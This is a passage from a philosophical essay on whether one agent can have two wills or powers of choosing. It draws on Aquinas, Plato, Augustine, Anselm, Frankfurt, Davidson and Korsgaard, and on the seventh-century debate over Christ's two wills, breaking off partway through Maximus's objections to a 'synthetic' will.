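Much of this disagreement is about words. The anaesthetised patient has no will in Hobbes's sense only because he reserves the word for an act, and he can still accept that she will be able to deliberate when she wakes up. The question in the last column does not depend on how we use "will". Whether two deliberations are going on in her depends on which of her appetites compete with each other, and whether she has two systems of intentions depends on which of her plans she adjusts to fit each other. Even Ryle, who would rather not count wills at all, needs to know whether he is judging the conduct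 of one agent or two.

We can treat the question of how many wills an agent has as a question about how many *centres of decision* she has. Considerations belong to the same centre if they compete with one another to settle what she does. A centre need not be an organ or a place in the brain, and someone who rejects the power of choosing can still ask how many centres there are. Someone who accepts the power must also ask whether each centre would need its own.

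By this test, the patient's conflict is evidence that she has only one centre. Her dread and her hope both bear on whether she signs, and if the dread had been a little stronger, she would have put down the pen. If she had two centres, one centre's reasons would affect the other only as one person's reasons affect another person, for example by persuasion or force.

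## When does one bearer have two powers rather than one?

Suppose the patient has two centres of decision. She might then have two powers of choosing, one for each centre, or a single power that works in two places, as a typist has one ability to type although she uses both hands. To decide which, we need a way of counting powers, and we can't count them by looking, because we see only what their bearers do.

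### Acts and objects

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle holds that before we can say what the power of perception is, we have to say what perceiving is, and before that, what is perceptible. But he does not give every activity its own power. Feeding and reproducing look quite different, yet he assigns both to a single power, the only one that plants have.

Aquinas argues in CCEL's *Whether the powers are distinguished by their acts and objects?*, an article of the *Summa*, that powers differ when their acts differ, and that acts differ when their objects do. Sight has colour as its object and hearing has sound, so they are two powers. A difference between objects counts only if it concerns what the power is directed to by its nature. Sight is directed to colour, so a person sees a man and a stone by the same power, and a musician and a grammarian too. Catholic Treasury Network, a theology website,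 gives the example of walking, running, shuffling, dancing and kicking, which are all variations of one power to move from place to place.

Aquinas considers the objection that his rule would require one power for seeing white and another for seeing black. He replies that the object of sight is colour, which white and black share, rather than white as such. The same reply applies to the patient's signing and cancelling, if she chooses something as good each time.

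The rule is less helpful in deciding how broadly to describe an object. Colour and sound are both perceptible qualities, and Aquinas recognises a higher power, the "common sense", which covers both because its object is more general. So we might count one power or two, depending on the description. Aquinas would say that we should describe the object as whatever the power concerns by its nature, but to do that we would already need to know the power's nature, which is what we were examining the object to discover.

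Philosophers of powers today have much the same difficulty. They usually distinguish powers by their *manifestations*, meaning what happens when something exercises them. An electron repels other electrons and attracts positrons, and Lowe asks what criterion would tell us whether this is one power or two. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, reports a continuing disagreement over whether a power can have several types of manifestation or only one. If it can have only one, there is a general power of choosing only if choosing is a single type of manifestation.

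Lowe also argued that if every property is a power, the method leads to a regress or a circle, because we would have to identify each manifestation by further powers, and those by their own manifestations. Azzano examines this argument in *Individuating Powers*. It is a problem for a theory of all properties, but we can tell what a patient has chosen without such a theory. *The Distinction of Powers*, the abstract of a talk, argues more generally that we should draw no distinction without a reason, and that a difference in type of manifestation is not a good enough reason to posit two powers. Even if that is right, we often have a better reason, which is that someone can lose one power and keep the other, as when people go deaf but can still see.

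### Two powers of the same kind

We can sort powers into kinds by their acts and objects, but we can't use these to count the powers of one kind. Peter's sight and Paul's sight both have colour as their object, and we count two powers because there are two bearers. Counting bearers can't settle whether one bearer has two powers of the same kind.

We could instead count powers by their *grounds*. A power's ground is whatever in the bearer gives it that power. A key can open a lock because of its shape. If a locksmith cut the same shape at both ends of a key, the key would seem to have this power twice, since filing down one end would not stop the other from working. Philosophers would describe these as two *tokens* of one *type* of power, just as two copies of a novel are two tokens of one type of book.

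However, two wills require two grounds, and describing one ground in two ways does not give the patient a second will. *The Subset View of Realization* discusses a double-counting problem that arises when a mental property and a physical property seem to give something the same powers. Suppose the patient's resolve gives her certain powers, and some state of her brain gives her those powers and others. If we credit her with one set from the resolve and a second set from the brain, we may have counted the same individual powers twice.

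Paul Audi has argued that one thing can't have two tokens of the same type of power, because nothing would distinguish them. In his view, a power token's identity depends partly on its bearer. If he is right, the key doesn't have two powers to open the lock. One reply is that a power token depends on an instance of a property, much as the instance depends on the thing that has it. The key has an instance of the right shape at each end, so it can have two tokens of the power. Audi could answer that the two ends are themselves individuals, each with one power. If we said the same about wills, the patient would contain two choosers and so would not be an example of one chooser with two wills.

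Medieval philosophers argued over whether one subject can have several forms of the same kind at the same time. In CCEL's *Whether there are two filiations in Christ?*, Aquinas says it cannot. A father of several sons therefore has one fatherhood, though if he also adopted a child he would have a second kind. If a human will is a form of this sort, one soul cannot have two human wills, but a single bearer might still have two wills that differ in kind. Suárez, however, thought that at least some forms that differ only in number can be in the same subject, and that if others can't, it is because nature avoids what is pointless. On his view, a second will of the same kind might be superfluous without being impossible. It might not even be superfluous, since it might choose differently from the first.

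### The example of two eyes

A person with two eyes seems similar to the key with two ends. She is one seer with one kind of power, sight, and two organs. She can shut either eye and see with the other. Aristotle says that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and that an eye that can't see is an eye only in name, like a statue's. This makes it sound as if each eye has its own power of sight.

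But if she loses her left eye, she loses part of her field of view and the depth perception that requires both eyes, not one of two complete powers. Brain damage could also leave her blind while both eyes stayed healthy, so neither eye is a complete ground of sight. It seems better to say that she has one power of sight, and that seeing with the left eye is one way of exercising it. The case for two powers would be stronger if each eye had its own nerves and its own part of the brain, and she could lose everything that served one eye and still see with the other.

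A reasonable test for two powers of the same kind is whether the bearer can have, lose and exercise each without the other. The test applies to the bearer as it is now, not as it would be if divided. Aristotle reports that when certain insects are cut in two, each piece can still sense and move, and he infers that each must also have desires. He does not conclude that the whole insect had two souls all along. He says that plants that survive division each had one soul actually and many potentially before the cut. In any case, cutting the insect produces two bearers with one power each, rather than one bearer with two powers.

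Having two wills would not be like having two eyes. *The Faculties Of The Soul*, a chapter from a handbook of Aquinas's philosophy, assigns a bodily organ to each sense but calls the will a "spiritual power". If the will has no organ, nobody could have a second will by having a second organ. If the will depends on the brain, a second set of the relevant parts is at least imaginable. But two eyes normally contribute to one view of a scene. If two supposed wills contributed to one decision in the same way, they would look like two sources of a single will, because only the combined decision would settle what the person does. If each could settle something without the other, they would have a better claim to be two wills, but they would not work together as eyes do.

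### Why Aquinas finds one will in one man

Thirteenth-century theologians had several candidates for a second human will in Christ. In *Christ's Two Wills in Scholastic Theology*, Barnes traces their discussions to Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, which distinguished a will of reason from a will of sensuality. The later *Summa fratris Alexandri* further divided the will of reason. Aquinas denies that any of these divisions gives Christ a second human will in the proper sense, and his reasons also apply to the patient.

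By "sensuality" he means the appetite of the senses, which makes the patient shrink from the knife. In the text at New Advent, he compares this appetite and the will to a surface and its colour. A surface is visible because of its colour, but the two are one visible thing. Likewise, the sensory appetite is a will only through its share in the will of reason, so we should not count it as another will.

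The comparison shows only that the appetite is not a second will. Aquinas agrees that it is a different power from the will, since animals have it without having reason. The argument also depends on the appetite having no reasoning of its own. If whatever makes the patient shrink from surgery could also take in evidence, weigh alternatives and get her out of the building, it would be doing what a will does, and calling it a will only "by participation" would be hard to justify.

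The other division comes from John of Damascus, who distinguished *thelēsis*, natural will, from *boulēsis*, rational will. Aquinas takes these to be willing an end and willing a means, two acts of one power since both aim at the good. An objector suggests that the patient might still have two wills of reason. Her senses and her intellect give her two appetites, so perhaps her intellect, which grasps things, and her reason, which works them out, should give her two as well. Aquinas accepts that different powers of apprehension bring different appetites, but replies that intellect and reason are the same power. He also declines to add a "will of piety", by which people recoil from another's suffering, because he sees this recoil as part of their natural aversion to what is bad.

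The test of separate loss slightly weakens the case that wanting ends and choosing means belong to one power. Someone with severe depression may still want to be well but be unable to choose any treatment. If she has lost the power to choose means and kept the power to want ends, they look like two powers. Aquinas could answer that the illness stops her from exercising her will but does not remove part of it. She also could not lose the power to want ends and keep the power to choose means, since nobody can choose something as a means without wanting an end. Even a distinct power of choosing means would therefore depend on the power of wanting ends. Aquinas's description of them as two acts of one power seems preferable.

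### Does every order have one first mover?

Aquinas also gives a shorter argument before his main answer. Every order has one first mover, and the will is the first mover of human acts, so one man has, properly speaking, only one will.

The opening premise could mean that every series of acts has some first mover, or that a single first mover starts everything one man does. The argument needs the second claim, which does not follow from the first. Every letter has a sender, but one person need not have sent them all. If the patient had two wills, one might move her to sign on Monday and the other to cancel on Tuesday, and each act would still have a first mover.

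Aquinas might reply that an order is more than a collection. An army is an order because its soldiers serve under one commander, and perhaps a person's actions belong together in a similar way. They often do. For example, the patient arranges time off work, packs a bag and stops eating the night before, all for the operation. But the actions of someone with two independent wills would not all belong to one such order, so we can't prove that nobody has two wills by assuming that everyone's actions belong to one order.

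An objector in the same part of the *Summa* uses a similar premise to argue that Christ has no human will. The objector says that the will is the first mover in whoever wills, but that in Christ the divine will moves everything human. Aquinas replies that God also moves the wills of the saints, and they still have wills of their own. A will therefore need not be the first mover in every respect. Aquinas can still deny that a man could have two human wills, one of which moves the other, because he holds that only God can move a will from within. His reply does not exclude two human wills if neither moves the other.

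The step from "one man" to "one will" is also hard to reconcile with a case that Aquinas himself thinks possible. In CCEL's *Whether one Divine Person can assume two human natures?*, he argues that a divine person who had taken on one human nature could take on another. Aquinas says we should call this person one man with two human natures, just as we call someone wearing two garments one clothed person. Since he also holds that a complete human nature includes a will, this one man would presumably have two human wills. They would not break the rule against two forms of the same kind in one subject, because each would belong to a different soul. So on Aquinas's principles, ordinary people have only one will because each has one human nature, not because each is one bearer.

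### Conditions for two wills

These arguments suggest four conditions for saying that one bearer has two wills:

1. **Two grounds.** Something in the bearer is enough to give it one of the wills, and something else is enough to give it the other.
2. **Two streams of judgement.** Each will has its own judgements about what is worth doing, and these inform what the bearer chooses by it.
3. **Separate exercise.** The bearer can choose by either will without choosing by the other.
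4. **Common ownership.** One and the same subject chooses by both.

Two grounds are easiest to accept when the wills differ in kind. Audi would object to two powers of the same type in one bearer, and Aquinas to two of the same kind in one soul. An opponent in *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, objects even to two natures, because one thing can have only one. Aquinas answers that this is true of the nature by which a thing exists at all. He says Christ exists by his divine nature and exists as man by his human nature. Aquinas thus allows two grounds, but only by making one more fundamental than the other.

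The condition about judgement comes from the view that, as Aquinas puts it in *question 79* of the *Summa*, the will follows the intellect. Two wills that had to follow the same final judgement could never choose differently. Voluntarists have less reason to accept the condition. According to the *Introduction*, they agreed that the will needs guidance from the intellect to choose. But on their view two wills could respond differently to the same guidance, so one stream of judgement might be enough.

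Separate exercise is not always necessary for having two powers. Aristotle observes that plants feed without perceiving, but that no mortal creature perceives without the power to feed, and he still treats the two powers as distinct. A will that depended on another might likewise be distinct from it if it differed in kind. If the two wills were of the same kind, it is hard to see what could show that there are two, other than their being exercised or lost separately.

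Common ownership is the hardest condition to define. In *question 76*, Aquinas argues that understanding and sensing belong to one man because the same man is conscious of doing both. By analogy, the patient would own both wills if she were conscious of choosing by each. *The Hypostatic Union*, another chapter of the Thomist handbook, describes Christ as a single intellectual and free subject with two natures, which places ownership in the person. These accounts could lead to different conclusions about someone who chose by a will without being conscious of doing so.

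Common ownership may conflict with having two streams of judgement, depending on what ownership is. If the patient is conscious of both sets of judgements, she will probably compare them, and once she weighs them against each other to decide what to do, they form one deliberation. If owning a choice means that it comes from one's single centre of decision, nobody can own choices from two centres, and the conditions are inconsistent. They are compatible if the owner is a person or a living body whose unity does not depend on a single deliberation. A defender of two wills then has to explain what makes the owner one, and why two complete grounds, each with its own judgements and choices, are not two agents who share a body.

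## Does a divided mind have two wills?

When the patient feels torn, she has no doubt that the dread and the resolve are both hers, so inner conflict easily meets the condition of common ownership. The other conditions for having two wills are harder to meet, because a conflicted mind may contain only opposed motives and a single power to decide between them. Philosophers who think the mind has real divisions disagree about what those divisions separate.

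### Plato's thirsty man

Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930) contains an early argument that inner conflict implies inner division. Socrates starts from the principle that the same thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A man who stands still while moving his hands is consistent with this principle, because one part of him is at rest and another part is moving. So is a top that spins on the spot, because it is at rest along its axis and in motion around its circumference.

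Socrates then counts wanting something and rejecting it as opposites, and observes that thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink. He insists that thirst is a desire for drink, not for good drink. Otherwise, a man who learned that the water was bad would stop being thirsty, and there would be no conflict to explain. But he still wants the drink while he refuses it, so whatever holds him back must differ from whatever makes him thirsty. Likewise, an archer pushes his bow away with one hand and draws it towards him with the other. Plato calls the part of the soul that thirsts "appetite" and the part that calculates "reason".

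Plato uses the story of Leontius to argue that the soul has a third part, besides reason and appetite. Leontius passed some corpses at a place of execution and wanted to look at them, though the idea repelled him. He covered his head for a while, then ran up to the bodies and angrily told his eyes to take their fill. Plato concludes that anger and appetite are different, because Leontius was angry with his own desire. He adds that anger isn't reason either, because small children have plenty of it before they can reason.

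The weak point in Plato's argument for a divided soul is the claim that wanting to drink and wanting not to drink are opposites in the way that motion and rest are. Nothing can be both moving and not moving, but a man can want to drink and also want not to, just as two ropes can pull a cart in opposite directions at once. Plato might answer that this takes two ropes. But the ropes need only correspond to two motives, and he is trying to show that the soul has lasting parts, each with many motives of its own.

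Plato's argument would also divide the soul further than he intends. Someone may crave a cheese for its taste and recoil from its smell. Both reactions belong to appetite, so by the same reasoning appetite itself should have parts. Plato could reply that the person craves the cheese in one respect and rejects it in another. But the same is true of the thirsty man, who wants the drink because it would quench his thirst and rejects it because it would harm him. The argument would then no longer show that his soul has parts.

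Even if the thirsty man's soul has two parts, they need not be two wills. The appetite in Plato's argument does not reason, so it makes no judgements of its own about what is worth doing. Plato is less strict a little later, where he says that the three parts of a temperate person share the belief that reason should rule. A part that can hold this belief is more like something that can choose. According to one of Shorey's notes, Descartes held in effect that the soul is a unit and that its supposed lower part is the body. On that view, the thirsty man would have one will, opposed by his body.

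### Augustine's two wills

In *Augustine on the “Divided Will”*, an extract from his *Confessions*, Augustine describes struggling over whether to give himself to God and to a celibate life. A new will to worship God had begun to form in him, but it could not yet overcome an older will that habit had strengthened. In a garden he tore his hair, beat his forehead and clasped his knee, and his limbs obeyed him each time. Yet he could not will what he wanted to will, though this required no limbs. He observes that the hand obeys the mind so promptly that we can hardly tell the command from the movement, but that the mind does not obey when it commands itself to will something.

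Augustine argues that the mind gives this command with only part of itself. If it wholly willed the thing, it would not need to order itself to will it, because it would already be willing it. He concludes that there are two incomplete wills, each having what the other lacks.

The Manichees, a religious group Augustine had once followed, thought that hesitation of this kind reveals two natures in a person, one good and one evil, each with its own mind. Augustine replies that if each conflicting will needed its own nature, we would have far more than two. A murderer may hesitate between poison and a dagger. Someone with a free day may be drawn to the circus, the theatre, a burglary and an affair, all at once and equally, but the Manichees don't say that he has four natures. Good wills also compete, as when a person wants to read St Paul, sing a psalm and discuss the gospel, but must pick one.

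Augustine also asks the Manichees about a Catholic who can't decide whether to go to the theatre or to his own church. They must either admit that the will drawing him to the church is good, which they don't want to do, or say that he has two evil natures, which contradicts their theory that one nature is good and the other evil.

A Manichee could answer that the man has a single evil nature with several impulses, and that only a conflict between good and evil involves both natures. But then the Manichee has accepted that one nature can have conflicting wills, and he can no longer infer two natures from somebody's hesitation. Augustine's argument defeats this inference without refuting the doctrine, which the Manichee may still hold on other grounds. Augustine also offers his own experience against the doctrine, saying that he was both the one who wanted to follow God and the one who did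 not.

The same argument counts against positing two powers. A man with four temptations does not need four powers of choosing, so Augustine's two wills need not be two powers either. The modern translation often calls them "urges" or "impulses", while the older one at CCEL keeps the word "wills". In the preceding chapter, the older translation has Augustine "partly to will, partly to nill", which suggests two strong inclinations, neither of them a decision or full volition. He also says that once a person chooses among such options, the one will that had been divided moves as a whole, whereas making a choice would not turn two powers into one.

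### Anselm's instrument and Scotus's angel

Anselm supplied a better vocabulary for this in *De concordia*, a late work on free choice from which METS Editions prints extracts. He says that "will" can mean an instrument, an inclination of that instrument, or the use of the instrument. The instrument is the power of willing, and its use is a volition. An inclination makes someone will a thing as soon as it comes to mind. Nearly everyone is inclined to will health, and a just man is inclined to will justice even while he sleeps. One person can be more strongly inclined to live justly than another, but Anselm says the instrument is no greater in one person than in another.

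He then describes two inclinations, which he also calls wills, one for happiness or advantage and the other for justice. God gave the first human beings both. They could not stop wanting to be happy, but they could abandon justice, and once they did, they could not get it back by their own efforts. People without justice can will only in accordance with the inclination for advantage.

So an agent can lose one of these "wills" and keep the other, which was the best test for two powers of the same kind. But here the test separates two inclinations. Neither can do anything without the instrument, and Anselm calls them, so to speak, instruments of that instrument. Losing one is like losing one of a camera's two lenses, which leaves the photographer with the same camera. Anselm makes this less clear by adding that the inclinations themselves will, but he seems to mean only that we will by means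 of them. Boler, a historian of medieval philosophy, also places the distinction within the will.

*Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness*, a 2013 blog post, retells Anselm's thought experiment in which God creates an angel and gives him only one inclination, the will for happiness. Anselm concludes that the angel could not will anything else. He would want as much happiness as he could conceive of, but he would not be unjust in wanting it, since he had no alternative. An angel with only the will for justice would also be unable to will otherwise, so he would deserve no credit for being just.

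Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, "Eudaemonism," Section 3.2.2* reports that Scotus adopted the first angel. In his version, the angel understands what would benefit him and cannot help wanting it above everything else, because he has nothing to hold himself back with. Since he cannot will otherwise, he has a rational appetite but not what Scotus calls a will. Giving him the affection for justice would therefore turn his appetite into a will rather than add a second will. This fits a passage Schumacher quotes, in which Scotus calls the two affections "nothing other than the same will", considered as a rational appetite and as free.

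Schumacher thinks Anselm and Scotus differ over how justice is related to happiness. For Anselm, people can be truly happy only if they are just, and they go wrong by failing to realise this. Scotus treats the affection for justice as a restraint on the desire for advantage, and he locates freedom in that restraint. Schumacher traces Scotus's version to John of La Rochelle, a Franciscan who around 1236 separated a natural will, fixed on certain goods, from a rational will that chooses freely. La Rochelle credited the distinction to John of Damascus, but Schumacher argues that he misread the source, because the Greek term he took to mean a rational will means only the natural will directed at a definite object. If she is right, a theory of two wills grew partly out of a distinction between a power and what it does.

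Immanuel Kant also used two words where English has one. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), *Wille* is practical reason, which gives the law that a person ought to follow, and *Willkür* is the power of choice, by which she adopts rules of her own and acts on them. She can choose against the law, so the two may conflict. But *Wille* never chooses an action, so Kant says it is neither free nor unfree. Henry Allison, a Kant scholar, describes them as the legislative and executive functions of one faculty. On this reading, a person who breaks the moral law still has only one will.

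### The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes inner conflict in terms of people's desires about their own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, so the word refers to a motive and not to a power. Someone who wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her has what he calls a *second-order volition*. He calls a creature a *wanton* if it has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it.

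Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the second desire to win. The craving wins anyway, and Frankfurt thinks the addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. On Frankfurt's definition the addict has only one will, the craving, and he does not want to have it. A second-order volition opposes the craving but fails to move him. Frankfurt adds that someone whose second-order desires conflict without resolution is in danger of having no second-order volition at all. Division at that level therefore leaves a person without a settled will, rather than with two wills.

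Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order volitions are only more desires. The addict could be as indifferent to them as a wanton is to hunger, and it is unclear why a desire should count as truly his merely because it is about another desire. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same difficulty. Watson followed Plato in distinguishing what a person values from what he merely wants. The addict's *valuational system* produces his judgements about what is best, and his *motivational system* consists of whatever moves him to act. When he takes the drug, his motivational system moves him to act against his judgement of what is best.

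Frankfurt replied in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) with the example of someone checking a sum. He could check it forever, but once he is sure of the answer, he can stop without being arbitrary because he expects further checks to agree. Committing oneself to a desire can end the series of higher-order desires in the same way. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt no longer requires a decision. A person is *wholehearted* if he is satisfied with his desires, meaning that he has no active wish to change his condition. Frankfurt also cites Augustine's description of the divided will as a disease of the mind.

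This stops the regress, but it doesn't fully answer Watson. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone may lack any wish to change because he is depressed or exhausted, and we would hesitate to say that his desires then represent where he stands. Watson later admitted that his own view has a similar gap, because people sometimes fully commit to something they don't consider best.

Frankfurt and Watson disagree about which of the addict's motives is really his, but it matters little to the number of wills he has which of them is right. His values can affect what he does only by motivating him, so his valuational system does not choose anything on its own. He has a single power of choosing, which his craving may have impaired.

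### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson had a different reason for dividing the mind. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), he borrows an example from Freud. A man walking in a park removes a branch from the path and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he worries that the branch may stick out and hurt someone, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path. Davidson asks us to suppose that the man judged, all things considered, that going back was not worth the trouble, and that he accepted the principle that one should act on such judgments.

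The man's wish to move the branch was a reason to go back, and he had already weighed it and found it insufficient. But the wish also made him disregard his principle, and here one mental state caused another without being a reason for it.

One person's desire often causes another person's action without being his reason for it. For example, a gardener who wants her neighbour to visit may grow a splendid flower, and the neighbour comes because he wants to see it. Davidson proposes that an irrational mind has parts that are related in the same way. The beliefs and desires within each part support one another, but those in one part affect the other parts only as causes, not as reasons.

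Davidson's divided mind comes closer to having two centres of decision than anything in Augustine or Anselm, because considerations belong to one centre only if they compete with one another, and they do not compete across the boundary Davidson draws. However, Davidson says that we need not think of the parts as independent agents, and he allows them to overlap. The wish to move the branch must be in both parts, since the man weighed it as a reason and was also moved by it in a way that bypassed his reasoning. The man also makes only one choice, to go back, which is distorted by something that is not a reason for it.

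The boundary may also explain little. Fear might make the patient forget the date of her operation, although being afraid is no reason to forget it. We can understand this without dividing her into a frightened part and a forgetful part. If a boundary exists wherever one mental state causes another without justifying it, then "boundary" is just a name for the irrationality we wanted to explain.

Plato's drinker, Augustine in the garden, the addict and the man with the branch also fail the test of separate exercise, because none of them chooses by one will while leaving the other unused, or makes two opposite choices at the same moment. Opposed motives are enough to explain these cases. That doesn't prove that each person has only one power, since two powers that always blocked each other might look the same from outside. A better case for two powers would need a mind whose parts each made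 their own choices, as some people think happens in dissociative disorders.

### Korsgaard on acting as a whole

Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that an agent must be unified to act at all. If a spasm moves the patient's arm, the movement is not something she does. Korsgaard thinks the same is true if the patient's strongest desire simply carries her along, as when dread drives her out of the hospital. Her leaving is an action only if we can attribute it to her as a whole and not to something at work in her.

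Korsgaard contrasts two ways of understanding inner conflict. On the *combat model*, reason and passion fight, and the person acts on whichever wins. She objects that this model leaves out the person, whose action would be no more her own if reason won than if passion did. On the *constitution model*, which she finds in Plato, a person resembles a city. If a gang of citizens attacks a neighbouring town, the city has not gone to war, because it acts only when its citizens follow their procedure for deciding together. Similarly, a person acts when she decides what to do in a way that represents her as a whole.

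Her example of someone who barely manages this is a student called Jeremy. He sits down to revise for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He enters a shop for a book he sees in the window, but before he can find it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking anything, in too much pain to study. Each step makes sense to him, but he accomplishes almost nothing.

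Even if Korsgaard is right that no action can come from only part of an agent, it doesn't follow that all of a person's actions come from the same unified source. A city might follow one constitution in winter and another in summer, and act as a whole under each. Aquinas's argument that every order has one first mover has the same gap, because it doesn't show that a person contains only one order.

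Korsgaard partly fills it in "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" (1989). She argues that a person can't carry out conflicting choices because she has only one body, and that most of what a person does takes long enough that she must rely on her later self to continue it. These are strong practical reasons to have a single way of deciding. But people can fail to do what they have practical reason to do, and Korsgaard accepts that unity comes in degrees. So the patient could have two wills and live very badly with them, provided that the choices she made by each were still hers. Korsgaard would say that they are hers only if she makes them as a whole. If each will decides without regard to the other, it is hard to see what could make the patient a whole, unless it is something true of her before she makes any choice, such as being one living human being.

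## Why did the doctrine of Christ's two wills assign the will to a nature?

Both sides of the seventh-century dispute over Christ's will accepted the definition made by the Council of Chalcedon in 451, that Christ is one person in two natures, divine and human. That person is the eternal Son of God, who became a human being without ceasing to be God. Both sides therefore agreed that Christ's choices were the Son's, but they disagreed about whether he had one power of choosing or two.

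Many Christians in Egypt, Syria and Armenia rejected Chalcedon, and the emperors in Constantinople wanted to win them back. As Hovorun (2003) explains in *Theological controversy in the seventh century concerning activities and wills in Christ*, the court first promoted the formula that Christ has a single activity. When this met resistance, the emperor Heraclius declared in a 638 document, the *Ecthesis*, that Christ has one will. Historians call this doctrine *monothelitism* and the rival doctrine, that he has two wills, *dyothelitism*.

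The most capable opponent of the new formula was the monk Maximus the Confessor, who debated Pyrrhus, a former patriarch of Constantinople, at Carthage in 645. *Two Wills In Christ?* (Watts, 2021) describes the surviving account as a showcase for Maximus's side, in which Pyrrhus raises every objection he can and concedes each time. A later imperial decree banned all talk of one will or two, and Maximus refused to accept it. He died in exile in 662, apparently after his opponents had cut off his tongue and right hand.

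His side won after his death. According to *The Sixth Ecumenical Council* (2001), a new council met in Constantinople on 7 November 680 and is said to have held eighteen sessions. *Extracts from the Acts. Session VIII* records that Macarius, the archbishop of Antioch, would confess only "one will and one theandric operation" ("theandric" means both divine and human). The bishops decided against him, declaring in *The Definition of Faith* that Christ's two natural wills are not contrary to each other, and that his human will "was not suppressed, but was rather preserved" when God united it to himself.

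The bishops also write that "each nature wills and does the things proper to it". Taken literally, this would make the natures agents, the mistake Locke warned against when he said that powers belong to agents. John of Damascus, who took many of his arguments from Maximus, writes more carefully in his chapter on Christ's wills (CCEL) that the same person wills in both natures.

### Rational life and the will

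John's first argument that the will is natural compares three forms of life:

1. Each form of life has powers that belong to it by nature. The life of plants has feeding, growth and reproduction, and the life of animals with senses has impulse.
2. What belongs in this way to rational life is freedom of will, which John equates with the will.
3. Christ had a human life with a rational soul.
4. So he had a human will.

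In *Opuscula*, a collection of his short works, Maximus the Confessor likewise holds that everything rational by nature has a will by nature. He adds that a nature that lacks an essential property is no longer that nature. A Christ without a human will would therefore not be a man at all, even a defective one.

The second step is reasonable, at least for human beings, because human reasoning includes working out what to do, and this would be pointless in a creature that could not act on the result. The step is open to doubt if "rational" means only able to reason, since we can imagine a mind that proves theorems but never acts.

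John also argues that nobody learns to will, just as nobody learns to think, sleep or be hungry. Parents can teach a child to wait her turn only if she can already choose to wait. John's premise is that natural things are unlearned, which does not imply that every unlearned thing is natural in his sense. For example, nobody learns to have a birthmark, but birthmarks are not part of human nature. John excludes such cases by adding that all human beings have the power of willing, and have it equally.

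Even so, the argument seems to prove too much. Every human being is a particular person, and nobody learns to be one. Yet both sides denied that Christ was a human person as well as a divine one. So something can be unlearned and common to all human beings without being part of what Christ took on when he became human. John could reply that the will is a power by which a person acts, whereas being a particular person is not a power. This is fair, but it relies on what a will is rather than on the fact that nobody has to learn it.

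### The argument from the Trinity

Christians hold that God is three persons, the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, who have one divine nature. Maximus and John use this doctrine to decide how to count wills:

1. Wills go either with persons or with natures.
2. If they go with persons, the three persons in God have three wills.
3. But the three persons have one will, because they are one God.
4. So wills go with natures.
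5. Christ has two natures.
6. So Christ has two wills.

John asks whether the Father wills as Father or as God. If he wills as Father, the Son must have a different will, because the Son is not the Father. If he wills as God, the Son and the Spirit do the same, since they are God too.

Pyrrhus said that a will implies someone who wills, and therefore that one person has one will. As Watts recounts, Maximus replied that someone who wills then equally implies a will, so God must have as many wills as persons. If God has one will, there is only one person, which was the heresy of Sabellius. Three persons would mean three wills, and because Maximus thought that different wills imply different natures, God would then have three natures, which he identified with the heresy of Arius.

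It would have been hard for Pyrrhus, or any other defender of one will, to reply that God has three wills that always agree. Constantine of Apamea, who defended one will at the council, insisted that Christ's one will was the very will of the Father and the Spirit.

A better reply would be that wills belong to natures in God but to persons in human beings, since Peter and Paul have the same nature and each has his own will. On this mixed rule, Christ has a divine will because he has the divine nature, but no human will because he is not a human person. The argument from the Trinity cannot exclude this by itself, because it concerns only how to count wills in God. Excluding it also requires the claim that human beings have wills because they are human, or evidence that Christ in particular had a human will.

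John looks for such evidence in the Bible. In Mark's gospel, Jesus enters a house and wants nobody to know, but cannot stay hidden. An almighty will would not have failed, so he must have wanted this as a man. St Paul says that Christ became obedient. John argues that only something with a will can obey, and that Christ cannot have obeyed as God, because God is subject to nobody. Obedience is the better evidence, because wanting to go unnoticed may be only a wish, which Reid would not count as an act of will.

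Maximus gives more weight to Christ's prayer in the garden of Gethsemane on the night before his death. Jesus asks his Father to let "this cup", his coming death, pass, and then says "not what I will, but what you will". The fourth-century theologian Gregory of Nazianzus had suggested that the first request expresses the attitude of ordinary people, who resist God. In a short text translated as *Human Freedom as the Pivot of the Providential Economy* (2002), Maximus asks who is speaking in the second half. The speaker can't be ordinary people who resist God, because the words express complete agreement with him. If the Son is speaking as God, we have to ascribe the wish to escape death to God as well. Maximus concludes that Christ says these words as a man and accepts his death by a human will.

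### Having a power and using it

Pyrrhus also objects that if the will is natural, people who have "one will" with God must have the same nature as God. Maximus answers that they share only the object of will, since they want what God wants. Pyrrhus then objects that someone who changes his will would have to change his nature. Maximus answers that only the use of the power changes, as when a person looks from one thing to another with the same eyes.

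In his *Opuscula*, Maximus compares the will to speech. Human beings can speak because they are human, but how Peter speaks depends on Peter. Likewise, the power of willing comes from human nature, while the mode of willing depends on the person. Christ can therefore have the same human power as Peter and still use it as only the Son of God would.

A third objection is that whatever is natural is compelled, so a natural will could not be free. Maximus replies that on this principle God and all rational creatures would act involuntarily, and only soulless things would act voluntarily. John adds that God is good by nature but not by necessity, because nobody could impose the necessity on him. This rules out compulsion from outside, but it would not satisfy Scotus, who thought that a power is not a will if its own inclination settles what it does.

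### One will made from two

Pyrrhus then offered a compromise. Some earlier theologians had spoken of a single "synthetic" nature in Christ, composed of the two, so perhaps his two natural wills compose one synthetic will. Hovorun thinks this was probably only a suggestion that came up in the debate and not a real monothelite doctrine. Maximus and John give four reasons against it:

- Only things that exist in their own right can form a compound, and a will exists only in something that has it.
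- If the two wills formed a compound, so would the other properties of the two natures, and Christ would have a single property made from being mortal and being immortal.
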